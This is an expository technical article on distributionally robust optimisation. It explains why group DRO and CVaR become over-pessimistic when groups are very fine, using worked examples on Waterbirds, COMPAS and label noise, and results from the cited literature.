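# Over-pessimism in distributionally robust optimisation with very fine-grained groups

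## What robust training over groups minimises

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of methods for training machine-learning models to cope with unfavourable data. Ordinary training minimises a model's average error on the training examples, whereas DRO minimises its error under the worst mix of data among those the designer wants to guard against. Often the designer divides the training data into groups, such as hospitals, dialects or topics, and training concentrates on whichever group the model handles worst. *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) dates the general idea to 1958.

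Distributionally robust optimisation can become over-pessimistic when the groups are very small and numerous. The worst group is then quite likely to be a few mislabelled, garbled or unavoidably hard examples, and training to reduce the loss on them can make the model worse at everything else.

### A classifier that fails on a rare group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds, an image dataset on which ordinary training fails predictably. Each image shows a bird cut from one collection of photographs and pasted onto a background from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land, so a model can get most answers right using only the background. Bird type and background define four groups. The smallest,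 waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

A standard image network with ordinary training classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group. The average can stay high because small groups have little effect on it. A group of 56 images makes up 1.2% of the training set, so a 40% error rate there lowers an average weighted by the training proportions by less than half a percentage point.

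Training works on a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on one example. For classifiers the usual choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This loss is near zero for a confident correct answer, 0.69 at even odds, and without upper limit for a confident wrong one. Write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on example $i$. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the technical name for ordinary training, solves

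$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta).$$

Every example has the same weight, $1/N$. DRO replaces this fixed average with a worst case:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its label, and $\mathcal{Q}$ is the uncertainty set (also called the "ambiguity set"), the collection of data distributions the designer wants protection against. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) describes the formula as a game between a learner, who chooses $\theta$, and an adversary, who chooses $Q$ to maximise the learner's loss. In practice, the adversary is a rule for weighting the data.

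Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* that if the data a model later encounters follow some distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$, its expected loss cannot exceed the worst-case expected loss over $\mathcal{Q}$, which training minimises. A larger set therefore gives a broader guarantee, but it also makes the learner guard against more distributions, including those that will never occur.

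### Three uncertainty sets as limits on weights

Most work on this problem uses one of three uncertainty sets, all of which contain only reweightings of the training data. Other sets, such as those based on the Wasserstein distance, also let the adversary alter the examples. With reweightings, the adversary maximises $\sum_i w_i \ell_i(\theta)$ over non-negative weights $w_i$ that sum to one. The three sets differ only in the further limits they place on these weights.

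**Group DRO.** The adversary may choose any mixture of $m$ predefined groups. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss in group $g$, and let $q_g$ be its weight. Then

$$\max_{q} \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \max_{g} L_g(\theta),$$

because a weighted average is never larger than its largest term, and the adversary can reach that term by putting all the weight on one group. The objective is simply the loss of the worst group. In terms of single examples, each member of a group of size $n_g$ gets weight $q_g/n_g$. The adversary cannot favour one waterbird on land over another. With this objective, and with regularisation strong enough to keep the network from fitting every training image, Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6%.

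**Conditional value at risk (CVaR).** This measure comes from finance, where it is the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes. As an uncertainty set it needs no group labels. The adversary may choose any subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, which for $N$ examples means the limit

$$w_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha N}.$$

The adversary maximises the weighted loss by giving the maximum weight to the examples with the highest losses until the weights sum to one. The result is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) describes this as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of that size. At $\alpha = 1$ this is the ERM objective, and at $\alpha = 1/N$ it is the largest single-example loss.

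Waterbirds shows a drawback of doing without group labels. To cover the waterbirds on land, $\alpha$ must be no larger than 56/4,795, or about 1.2%. But a CVaR set of that size also covers every other collection of 56 images, so if the dataset has 56 wrong labels, the adversary can choose those images.

**An f-divergence ball.** Here the adversary may choose any distribution close enough to the training distribution $P$. An f-divergence measures closeness by

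$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{Q}{P}\right)\right],$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. The ratio $Q/P$ is the factor by which the adversary scales an example's ordinary weight, so a ball of radius $\rho$ is again a limit on weights:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(N w_i) \le \rho.$$

The choice $f(t) = t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for weights on $N$ examples equals $\sum_i w_i \log(N w_i)$. It is zero when the weights are equal and $\log N$ when one example has all the weight. Spreading the weight evenly over a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples gives a divergence of $\log(1/\alpha)$. For the 4,795 Waterbirds images, the maximum is about 8.5, and spreading the weight evenly over the 56 images of waterbirds on land gives about 4.45.

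A KL ball limits the total departure from equal weights but does not separately cap the weight on any one example. With a radius of 0.5, which Hu and colleagues used in their experiments, the adversary can put almost a tenth of all the weight on a single image if it leaves the other weights nearly equal, even though 0.5 is small compared with 8.5.

Another common choice, $f(t) = (t-1)^2$, gives the chi-square divergence. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that every distribution in the CVaR set lies within a chi-square ball of radius $1/\alpha - 1$.

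The same limits can apply to groups instead of examples. Soma and colleagues use the objective $\min_\theta \max_{q \in Q} \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$, where $Q$ can be any convex set of group weights that includes the uniform weights. If $Q$ contains all possible weights, this is group DRO. If $Q$ caps each weight, it is CVaR over groups, the average loss of the worst few groups, which becomes ordinary CVaR when every group holds just one example. If the reference weights are unequal, the cap scales with them. In *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), for example, a group with reference weight $d_0(g)$ can receive at most $d_0(g)/\alpha$. A designer can therefore set the size of the groups separately from how much their weights can vary.

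### The training loop

Finding the worst group exactly at every step would be slow, and jumping from one worst group to the next makes training unstable. The usual algorithm shifts the weights gradually while the model trains. It starts from equal weights, or from weights proportional to group size, and repeats four steps:

1. Measure the average loss $L_g$ of each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $\exp(\eta L_g)$, where $\eta$ is a small positive step size.
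3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Adjust the model by a gradient step on the weighted loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta)$, where $\eta_\theta$ is the learning rate.

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in this form, but with a more cautious estimate of each group's loss. The standard version, by Sagawa and colleagues, updates from small random batches, and they report a running time within 5% of ordinary training.

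Suppose the four Waterbirds groups have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.2, equal weights, and $\eta = 0.1$. After one round the weight of the last group rises from 25% to 26.9%. If the losses stayed the same, it would reach 97% after fifty rounds. Normally the model improves on the group that gains weight, so that group's loss falls closer to the others and its weight grows more slowly. If the model cannot improve on a group, the loss stays high and the weight keeps rising.

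The loop also has a long memory. Starting from equal weights, the ratio between the weights of two groups $g$ and $h$ after $T$ rounds is

$$\frac{q_g}{q_h} = \exp\!\Big(\eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(L_g^{(t)} - L_h^{(t)}\big)\Big),$$

so every past difference in loss still counts in full. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, ran into this when they used the loop to divide training between mathematics, code and instruction following for a small language model. A brief burst in the code loss pushed that domain's weight from 0.30 to 0.56. The weight stayed high until the end of training, although code was no longer the worst domain.

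Their derivation of the update explains why nothing pulled it back. The new weights in steps 2 and 3 are the exact solution of

$$\max_{q} \; \sum_g q_g L_g - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^{\text{previous}}).$$

The KL term penalises the adversary for moving away from its weights in the previous round. Because it does not penalise distance from the initial weights, it does not limit how far the adversary can move over many rounds.

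More groups also make the game slower to solve. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove a bound under which the number of steps grows with the square of the number of groups. Soma and colleagues reduce this to roughly proportional growth and prove that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor.

### Two meanings of "pessimistic"

Both critics and users of DRO call it too pessimistic, and they do not all mean the same thing.

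In one sense, a method is pessimistic if it guards against implausible distributions. Sagawa and colleagues use the word this way when they reject divergence balls around the training distribution in favour of groups. They cite *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020), which attributes the problem to the difference between observed and expected loss. An adversary that may reweight inputs and labels together can pick out examples whose loss is high by chance.

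Suppose that nine in ten of a set of identical-looking images are labelled "waterbird" and one in ten, chosen at random, "landbird". The best prediction is a 90% probability of waterbird, which gives an average loss of 0.33. A CVaR adversary with $\alpha = 0.1$ puts all its weight on the images labelled "landbird", where the loss is 2.30. The learner's best response is to predict 50%, which lowers the loss on those images to 0.69 but more than doubles the average loss, also to 0.69. The higher average loss brings no benefit, because no future set of such images will all be labelled "landbird". Duchi and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the adversary reweight only the inputs, with the probability of each label given the input held fixed.

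Hu and colleagues have a different criticism of DRO with an f-divergence ball, which is that its caution adds no robustness in classification. They prove that it tends to end with the classifier that is best for the training distribution, which is what ERM already aims for.

The argument is simplest when the loss is one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one. The adversary can then increase the loss only by shifting weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones, and how much it gains depends only on how many mistakes there are. With a CVaR limit, an error rate $e$ becomes a worst-case error rate of $e/\alpha$, up to a maximum of one. A classifier with a lower ordinary error rate therefore also has a lower worst-case error rate, unless the worst-case rates of both classifiers being compared have reached one. Real training uses smoother losses, for which the results need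 more assumptions. One of the theorems, for models with a single real-valued output, shows that a stationary point of the DRO problem (where the gradient vanishes) is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which makes the model more sensitive to outliers.

Their experiments, with linear models on eight datasets, mostly fit the theory. On Adult, a census dataset, ERM and DRO over single examples had nearly the same ordinary error (15.3% and 15.4%) and the same error under the worst shift in class proportions (30.4%). When the adversary could reweight only whole classes, the worst-case error fell to 19.1%, but the ordinary error rose to 18.7%. On a satellite-image dataset, however, the class-based version only matched ERM in the worst case, and DRO over single examples was clearly worse than both.

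Over-pessimism proper, the fault that concerned Sagawa and colleagues, means guarding against implausible distributions at the expense of plausible ones. But both faults come from an adversary that can set the weight of each example separately. Both teams responded by putting examples into groups and requiring the adversary to give every example in a group the same weight.

### Too coarse or too fine

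Coarse groups can hide the failure that group DRO is meant to correct. If the designer of a Waterbirds classifier had grouped the images by bird type alone, the 56 waterbirds on land would share a group with all the waterbirds on water and make up 5% of that group. An error rate of 40% among them would add only two percentage points to the group's error, which would give the adversary almost nothing to act on. Even the usual four groups may be too coarse, since Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, find that models trained with group DRO remain vulnerable to shifts inside a group.

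Splitting the groups further exposes more such failures and averages each example's loss with fewer others. With 4,795 groups of one image each, the group DRO objective would be the highest loss of any image in the dataset. Oren and colleagues reject that objective for language models as far too conservative, because the worst-case distribution would consist of a single data point. Problems can arise well before groups shrink to single examples. Soma and colleagues warn that when an algorithm generates the groups automatically, a few outlier groups may be enough to make the worst-group objective useless.

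## Why weight concentrates as groups become finer

The smaller the groups, the more likely it is that the worst one is bad for a reason that a better model would not fix. There are three such reasons:

1. Outliers. A small group has few ordinary examples to dilute a wrong label.
2. Sampling noise. The average of a few losses is an unreliable estimate, and the largest of many unreliable estimates is usually too high.
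3. Unavoidable difficulty. Some inputs do not determine their labels, and fine groups separate them from easier inputs.

All three matter because group DRO selects a maximum, and splitting groups can only push that maximum up.

### Splitting groups never lowers the worst-group loss

*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) notes that, for a fixed model, the adversary's linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible weights, where the worst group has all the weight. This holds however small the difference in loss is, so if two groups have losses of 1.01 and 1.00, the first gets all the weight.

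Now split a group $g$ of size $n_g$ into subgroups $g_1, \dots, g_k$ of sizes $n_1, \dots, n_k$. The group's mean loss is a weighted average of the subgroups' means, so

$$L_g = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{n_j}{n_g} L_{g_j} \;\le\; \max_j L_{g_j}.$$

When a group is split, at least one subgroup has a higher mean loss than the whole group, unless all the subgroups have the same mean loss. Splitting the worst group therefore raises the worst-group loss, or leaves it unchanged if the subgroups' mean losses are equal. Splitting any other group raises it only if one of the new subgroups has a higher mean loss than the current worst group. Since splitting never lowers the worst-group loss at any setting of the model's parameters, it also can't lower the minimum worst-group loss that training can reach.

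Refining the groups never shrinks the uncertainty set, the set of distributions available to the adversary. Any mixture of the old groups is also a mixture of the new ones, with each subgroup taking its proportional share of the old group's weight, and the new groups allow many mixtures that the old ones did not.

### Ten wrong labels among a thousand examples

Suppose a classifier is partway through training on 1,000 examples. The loss is 0.2 on each of 890 ordinary examples, 1.0 on each of 100 examples from a real minority, and 5.0 on each of 10 mislabelled examples from the majority. The average loss is 0.328.

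With the two true groups, the majority's mean loss is 0.253, because 890 ordinary examples dilute the ten wrong labels. The minority's mean loss is 1.0, so it gets all the weight, as the designer intended.

Suppose that the designer then splits the majority at random into subgroups of size $s$. A subgroup with $k$ wrong labels has a mean loss of $0.2 + 4.8k/s$, which exceeds the minority's 1.0 whenever $s$ is below $6k$. A single wrong label is enough once $s$ is below 6. At $s = 10$, two wrong labels must fall in the same subgroup. (Splitting the minority changes nothing here, since its examples all have the same loss.)

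| Subgroup size | Majority subgroups | Wrong labels needed in one subgroup to beat the minority | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45 | 4 | 0.2% |
| 15 | 60 | 3 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 90 | 2 | 37% |
| 5 | 180 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 900 | 1 | 100% |

The change is abrupt. With the same model and data, the minority almost always keeps the weight when subgroups are of 15 and always loses it when they are of 5.

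In the usual training loop, subgroups with only a slightly higher loss can also take most of the weight, given time. If both populations are split into subgroups of five and each wrong label falls in a different subgroup, the ten contaminated subgroups each have a loss of 1.16, while the minority's twenty each have a loss of 1.0. If all 200 subgroups start with equal weight, the contaminated ones have 5% of the total and the minority 10%. With a step size of 0.1 and fixed losses, the contaminated subgroups overtake the minority after 44 rounds and have 98% of the weight after 300. In a real run the losses would change, but a wrong label's loss tends to stay high unless the model memorises the label.

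Assuming a random split is also fairly optimistic, because wrong labels often have a common source, such as one careless annotator, and an algorithm that groups similar examples may put them together. If all ten were in one group, that group would have a higher average loss than the minority at any size up to 59.

The inequality applies only when the new groups split the old ones, so more groups do not always give a higher worst-group loss. If the designer instead divided all 1,000 examples at random into ten groups of 100, the worst group would typically have a mean loss of about 0.4, which would hide the minority's high loss.

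### One example per group

With one example per group, group DRO minimises the highest loss of any example. In the 1,000-example data set, the adversary now picks a mislabelled example with a loss of 5.0. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, observe that even one outlier can make the solution of this problem meaningless. For example, suppose a model with a single parameter summarises 1,000 adult heights by one number, and the loss is the distance from that number. The maximum loss is smallest at the midpoint between the shortest and the tallest person, which is 175 cm if heights range from 150 to 200 cm. If someone types 1,750 instead of 175 in one record, the midpoint jumps to 950 cm, while the mean rises by less than 2 cm.

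Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler nevertheless argue for minimising the maximum loss in some settings, because a low average loss can hide errors on rare examples. They prove that a few rare examples can be enough to learn from, because the typical examples have already ruled out most candidate models. But this works only if training continues until the model gets the rare examples right, which minimising the average loss does little to encourage.

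Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler tested the idea on face detection with a small image network. Their algorithm drew half of each batch uniformly and half according to the adversary's weights. It reached a test error of 0.14% after 27 passes through the data, whereas ordinary training was still at 0.35% after 14,000 passes. However, the data were unusually clean. Before the experiment, they had discarded every image that a conventionally trained network of the same design misclassified, which probably removed most of the wrong labels as well.

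One analysis of data with outliers assumes that the outliers are fewer than the rare examples. One remedy it considers is training on a random subsample small enough to miss the outliers. In its worked example, a 97% guarantee of success requires about 4,600 rare examples per outlier. The guarantee is surely too loose, but the 1,000-example data set has only ten rare examples per outlier. Much of the disagreement about worst-case training depends on this ratio, which designers seldom know. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, a 2026 paper on language models, still describes outliers as tending to dominate DRO's worst case.

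CVaR, which caps the weight on each example, lies between the maximum loss and the average loss. In this data set, for $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.11,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = 1 + \frac{0.04}{\alpha},$$

and the wrong labels have a share $0.01/\alpha$ of the weight. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the objective is 1.4. The ten wrong labels have 10% of the weight and account for 36% of the loss, while 90 of the 100 minority examples have the remaining weight. At $\alpha = 0.02$ the wrong labels have half the weight. At $\alpha = 0.01$ the objective is 5.0 and covers nothing but wrong labels.

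Splitting groups more finely also raises the CVaR objective if each group's cap is proportional to its size, but the cap limits the increase. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the objective rises from 1.0 with the two true groups to 1.4 when each example is its own group. Without a cap, it rises from 1.0 to 5.0.

### Chance differences between groups

Weight can concentrate on arbitrary groups even when every label is correct and all groups are equally hard. Take $n$ examples in $m$ groups of equal size, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the loss across examples. Each group's mean loss is an average over $n/m$ examples, so its standard deviation around the true value is $\tau = \sigma\sqrt{m/n}$. The adversary shifts weight towards the group with the largest of these $m$ chance deviations.

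A short argument, which *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) sets out, shows how large that is. Let the deviations $X_1, \dots, X_m$ be normally distributed with mean zero. For any $\delta > 0$, the exponential of $\delta$ times the largest deviation is at most the sum of the exponentials of all of them. Jensen's inequality then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_g X_g\Big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\delta}\log \sum_{g=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\delta X_g}\big] \;=\; \frac{\log m}{\delta} + \frac{\tau^2 \delta}{2}.$$

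The right-hand side is smallest at $\delta = \sqrt{2\log m}/\tau$, where it equals $\tau\sqrt{2\log m}$. Substituting for $\tau$ gives the estimate

$$\text{largest chance deviation} \;\approx\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2m\log m}{n}}.$$

For independent deviations there is also a lower bound, a little under half as large, so the formula has the right rate of growth. It does overstate the value somewhat when $m$ is moderate. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random graphs, gives a more exact expression, which subtracts

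$$\tau\,\frac{\log\log m + \log 4\pi - 2\gamma}{\sqrt{8\log m}}, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.577.$$

The results for 10,000 examples and $\sigma = 1$ are as follows.

| Groups | Examples per group | Simple estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.18 | 1.03 |

Going from 10 groups to 1,000 multiplies the simple estimate by 17. A factor of 10 comes from the smaller groups' less reliable averages, and a factor of 1.7 comes from having more groups in which an extreme average could occur. The minority's loss in the 1,000-example data set was about 0.75 above the majority's. At this noise level, a real difference of that size would stand out clearly among 100 groups, but among 1,000 groups at least one ordinary group would probably look worse by chance.

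The normal approximation underestimates the largest loss when groups are very small, because losses have a long upper tail. In the earlier data set, the losses of the 900 majority examples have a standard deviation of 0.50. If each example is its own group, the formula predicts a largest loss of about 2.1, but the largest is 5.0. Outliers and sampling noise overlap here, because a large part of the noise comes from which groups a few extreme losses happen to fall into.

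The same bias affects measurements of how unequally a model treats different groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated a classifier on 5,000 people divided evenly into 5 to 150 groups. Every common measure of disparity they tried, including the gap between the best and worst group, was too high on average. The error grew with the number of groups and appeared even when the true accuracy was the same in every group.

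In another of their simulations, 100 groups of 50 people all had a true accuracy of 80%. Chance would typically put the worst group's measured accuracy at about 65%. Lum and colleagues computed standard 95% confidence intervals for the variance between groups in 1,000 such data sets, and none contained the true value, zero. For a real classifier trained on the Adult census data, the usual calculation indicated significant differences in the true positive rate by race and by age. After they corrected for sampling noise, the data were compatible with no difference. The classifier may still have been unfair, since small groups also make real differences hard to detect.

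A small group's training loss can also be misleadingly low, because a flexible model can fit a few examples closely without learning anything that carries over to new ones. In one of the Waterbirds models that Sagawa and colleagues trained with group DRO and strong regularisation, accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower on test data than on training data in the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower in the largest. To compensate, they add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant that the designer tunes. This doesn't change the groups' ranking if they are all the same size, but otherwise it shifts weight towards the smallest groups, whose average losses are also the noisiest. That may well be worthwhile with four groups of at least 56 examples each, but it could make the concentration worse with hundreds of tiny groups.

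Noise can even determine which group an example belongs to. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) group prompts by how often a language model has recently solved them, counting a prompt as solved if at least one of eight attempts is correct. A prompt near a group boundary could switch back and forth by chance. To prevent this, their method moves a prompt only when its average success rate has crossed the boundary by a set margin.

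### Inputs that no model can predict

More data reduces sampling noise if the number of groups stays the same, and better annotation removes wrong labels, but neither helps when the input does not contain the answer.

Suppose that some photographs are so blurred that either label is equally likely. No model can get its expected loss on them below 0.69. In a coarse group, they may receive little weight. If they make up a tenth of the group and the other images have a loss of 0.2, the group's mean loss is only 0.25. In a group of their own, their loss stays at or above 0.69 throughout training. Once the model has brought a real minority's loss down to 0.5, the blurred images are the worst group. If the two losses stay at 0.69 and 0.5, the usual loop with a step size of 0.1 multiplies the blurred images' weight relative to the minority's by about 300 over the next 300 rounds, even though the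 extra weight cannot lower their loss.

Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, describe the same problem for data from bad cameras. The loss on such data is systematically higher, so plain group DRO optimises for that source alone. Performance there improves slightly but gets much worse on every other source, until the rest are about as bad as the deficient one. Słowik and Bottou prefer to fix the data collection.

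Good data can also be unavoidably difficult. Oren and colleagues found that training language models with CVaR over topics focused almost entirely on hard topics such as long news stories. News is less predictable than restaurant reviews, so even an excellent model has a higher loss on it. The adversary would still put more weight on news even if the model were close to the best possible on news and far from it on reviews. Using excess loss, the difference between a group's loss and the lowest achievable loss for that group, is meant to correct this.

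### How many groups share the weight at the optimum

The corner argument holds for a fixed model, but training changes the losses. As the model improves on the worst group, it often gets worse on another, until several groups tie for the highest loss. The adversary then can't raise the weighted loss by moving weight among them, and if the weights are mixed correctly, the learner can't lower it by changing the model.

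Suppose a model predicts a single number $c$, and two groups with targets of 0 and 1 have losses of $c^2$ and $(c-1)^2$. The prediction that minimises the larger loss is $c = 0.5$, where each group has a loss of 0.25 and half the weight. A third group with a loss of $(c-0.3)^2$ has a loss of only 0.04 at that point, so adding it changes neither the prediction nor the weights. Even if a thousand more groups with targets between 0 and 1 were added, the two extreme groups would still have all the weight.

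In general, for convex losses and a model with $d$ parameters, the adversary needs at most $d+1$ groups. *Identification of Active Subfunctions in Finite-Max Minimisation via a Smooth Reformulation* (2024) gives the facts behind the first step of the proof. For differentiable losses without constraints on the parameters, a model $\theta^*$ minimises the largest group loss exactly when there are weights on the tied groups for which

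$$\sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta^*) = 0.$$

Zero is then a weighted average of the tied groups' gradients, which are vectors with $d$ entries. By Carathéodory's theorem, zero is also a weighted average of at most $d+1$ of these gradients. With those weights, the groups' weighted loss still has zero gradient at $\theta^*$, so $\theta^*$ minimises it too, and every other group can have weight zero. Hanneke, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for ERMs*, prove the closely related result that any weighted mixture of strictly convex functions has the same minimiser as some weighted mixture of at most $d+1$ of them.

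With ten parameters and 1,000 groups, the worst case therefore involves at most eleven groups. Making the groups finer gives the adversary more candidates, including groups with unlucky samples or contaminated data, without raising this limit.

*Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports a similar pattern for adversaries that can also alter the examples. With $N$ training examples, a worst-case distribution for a fixed decision needs at most $N+1$ distinct points. When the decision has $n$ variables and must itself be optimal, the distribution can need $N+n+1$. According to the paper, ordinary training on the final worst-case distribution is certain to recover the robust solution only if that distribution has a single best model, as it does when the loss is strictly convex.

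The limit of $d+1$ is of no practical use for a neural network, which may have millions of parameters and has a non-convex loss. In that case, concentration depends on the groups' losses and on how quickly the weights respond to them. *STaR-DRO* (2026) tests a group-reweighting method on nine groups. With the default settings, the two heaviest groups had about a quarter of the weight each, and the other seven shared the remaining half. An extreme setting put more than 94% on two groups and exactly zero on another. *STaR-DRO* considers this undesirable even though the favoured groups really were hard, because groups that are not currently the worst may still need attention.

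Part of the theory still holds for neural networks. Słowik and Bottou prove that if the group losses are differentiable, any local minimum of group DRO is also a stationary point of ordinary training on some fixed mixture of the groups. That point could be a maximum of the mixture's loss instead of a minimum, but they expect this to be rare in large networks. In practice, then, group DRO amounts to ordinary training on a reweighted data set, and when the groups are very fine, a few bad examples may receive most of the weight.

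## What concentrated weight does to the trained model

When the adversary puts most of its weight on a few bad examples, the effect on the model depends largely on whether the model can fit them. A model that cannot fit them may get worse on the rest of the data by trying. A network large enough to memorise them soon has almost no loss on any example, and then the weights stop mattering. In classification, an adversary that can weight every example separately may also leave the model no more robust than ordinary training would.

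### Harm from outliers

The most direct evidence of harm comes from COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained a small neural network on 5,049 examples, separately with ERM, CVaR and DRO over a chi-square ball. None of these methods used group labels in training, so CVaR and chi-square DRO in effect treated every example as its own group. They then measured average accuracy and accuracy in the worst of four overlapping groups (White, Others, Male and Female).

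Both DRO methods did worse than ERM on both measures, and their accuracy fluctuated from one epoch (a full pass through the data) to the next. But their losses fell steadily on both training and test data, which suggests that the optimiser was working properly and the problem was the objective.

To check whether outliers were responsible, Zhai and colleagues trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss, and repeated this with a new model on the remaining data. After five rounds they had removed 1,000 examples, about a fifth of the total. On the other 4,049, both DRO methods trained stably and performed well. The researchers then flipped 20% of the labels in this cleaned set at random. ERM did only slightly worse, but both DRO methods again became much less accurate and less stable.

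The removal step is weaker evidence than the label flipping. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss some outliers and discard some ordinary examples. Discarding ordinary examples is probably a serious problem on COMPAS, where the best models get only about 69% of test cases right. At that rate a model would misclassify more than 1,500 training examples, and many of those are presumably accurate records of people whose behaviour the data cannot predict. Removing the 1,000 worst-fitted examples therefore makes the training set easier to fit as well as cleaner.

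The random flips avoid this problem because they add errors without removing anything. But 20% is a lot of wrong labels, enough that a CVaR adversary with $\alpha$ at or below 0.2 can put all its weight on mislabelled examples if the model has learned the true pattern.

With well-chosen settings, DRO did little damage on COMPAS, and it helped the worst group considerably on one of two larger data sets. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

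| Data set | ERM | CVaR | Chi-square DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3 / 68.8 | 68.5 / 68.2 | 67.9 / 67.3 |
| CelebA (hair colour in photographs) | 95.0 / 53.9 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 83.9 / 67.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 92.0 / 64.6 | 89.1 / 63.9 | 90.1 / 65.6 |

On CelebA, CVaR raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points but lowered average accuracy by about 12. On CivilComments, the differences in worst-group accuracy were within the margin of error. These figures also somewhat overstate DRO's performance, because Zhai and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to pick the best epoch. On CelebA, the average accuracy of CVaR had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points across epochs, against 0.7 for ERM, so a designer without group labels could easily stop training at a bad epoch.

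More recent results for image classifiers support the same conclusion. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) reports that CVaR and two other methods that don't use group labels generally beat ERM, but only modestly. Methods that used group labels, including group DRO, gained more.

### No gain in robustness

Weighting examples separately causes problems even on clean data, without outliers, because DRO with an f-divergence ball still tends to favour the same classifier as ERM. Three theorems by Hu and colleagues support this result under different assumptions about the loss and the model.

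The first theorem is about the zero-one loss, which simply counts mistakes. Let $R(\theta)$ be a classifier's ordinary error rate and $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ its worst-case error rate over the ball. For any two classifiers, if $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1) < 1$, then

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1) < R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2) \iff R(\theta_1) < R(\theta_2).$$

If the worst-case error rate $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1)$ of a classifier $\theta_1$ is already 1, every classifier with an equal or higher ordinary error rate also has a worst-case error rate of 1. The theorem needs no assumptions about the model or the data. With a KL ball of radius 0.5, for example, an ordinary error rate of 10% gives a worst-case rate of about 50%, and 20% gives about 66%. A designer who chooses settings by this worst-case error rate will therefore choose the ones with the lowest ordinary error.

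Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, prove the same for CVaR and get around it by picking one of several models at random for each prediction. Suppose five models are each 90% accurate and no two of them misclassify the same example. Each model alone has a CVaR error rate of 100% at $\alpha = 0.1$, because its mistakes make up the worst tenth of examples. Picking among the five at random lowers this to 20%, because each example has at most a one-in-five chance of being misclassified. The average accuracy is still 90%, so the improvement comes from spreading the same number of mistakes over more examples.

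The second theorem covers the smoother losses used in real training, but in an idealised setting where the learner knows the true distribution and can choose any function as its model. It also assumes that $f$ is differentiable and that the loss, like the logistic and cross-entropy losses, treats the classes symmetrically and would lead ERM to the most accurate possible classifier. Under these conditions, a DRO solution predicts the most probable label under the training distribution wherever the adversary puts weight, and at least one solution does so everywhere.

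DRO can make the model less confident, but it does not reverse the decision. In the earlier example, nine in ten of the identical-looking images were labelled "waterbird". The adversary could push the model's predicted probability of "waterbird" from 90% down to 50%, but no lower. If it fell below 50%, the images labelled "waterbird" would have the higher loss, and the adversary would switch to those.

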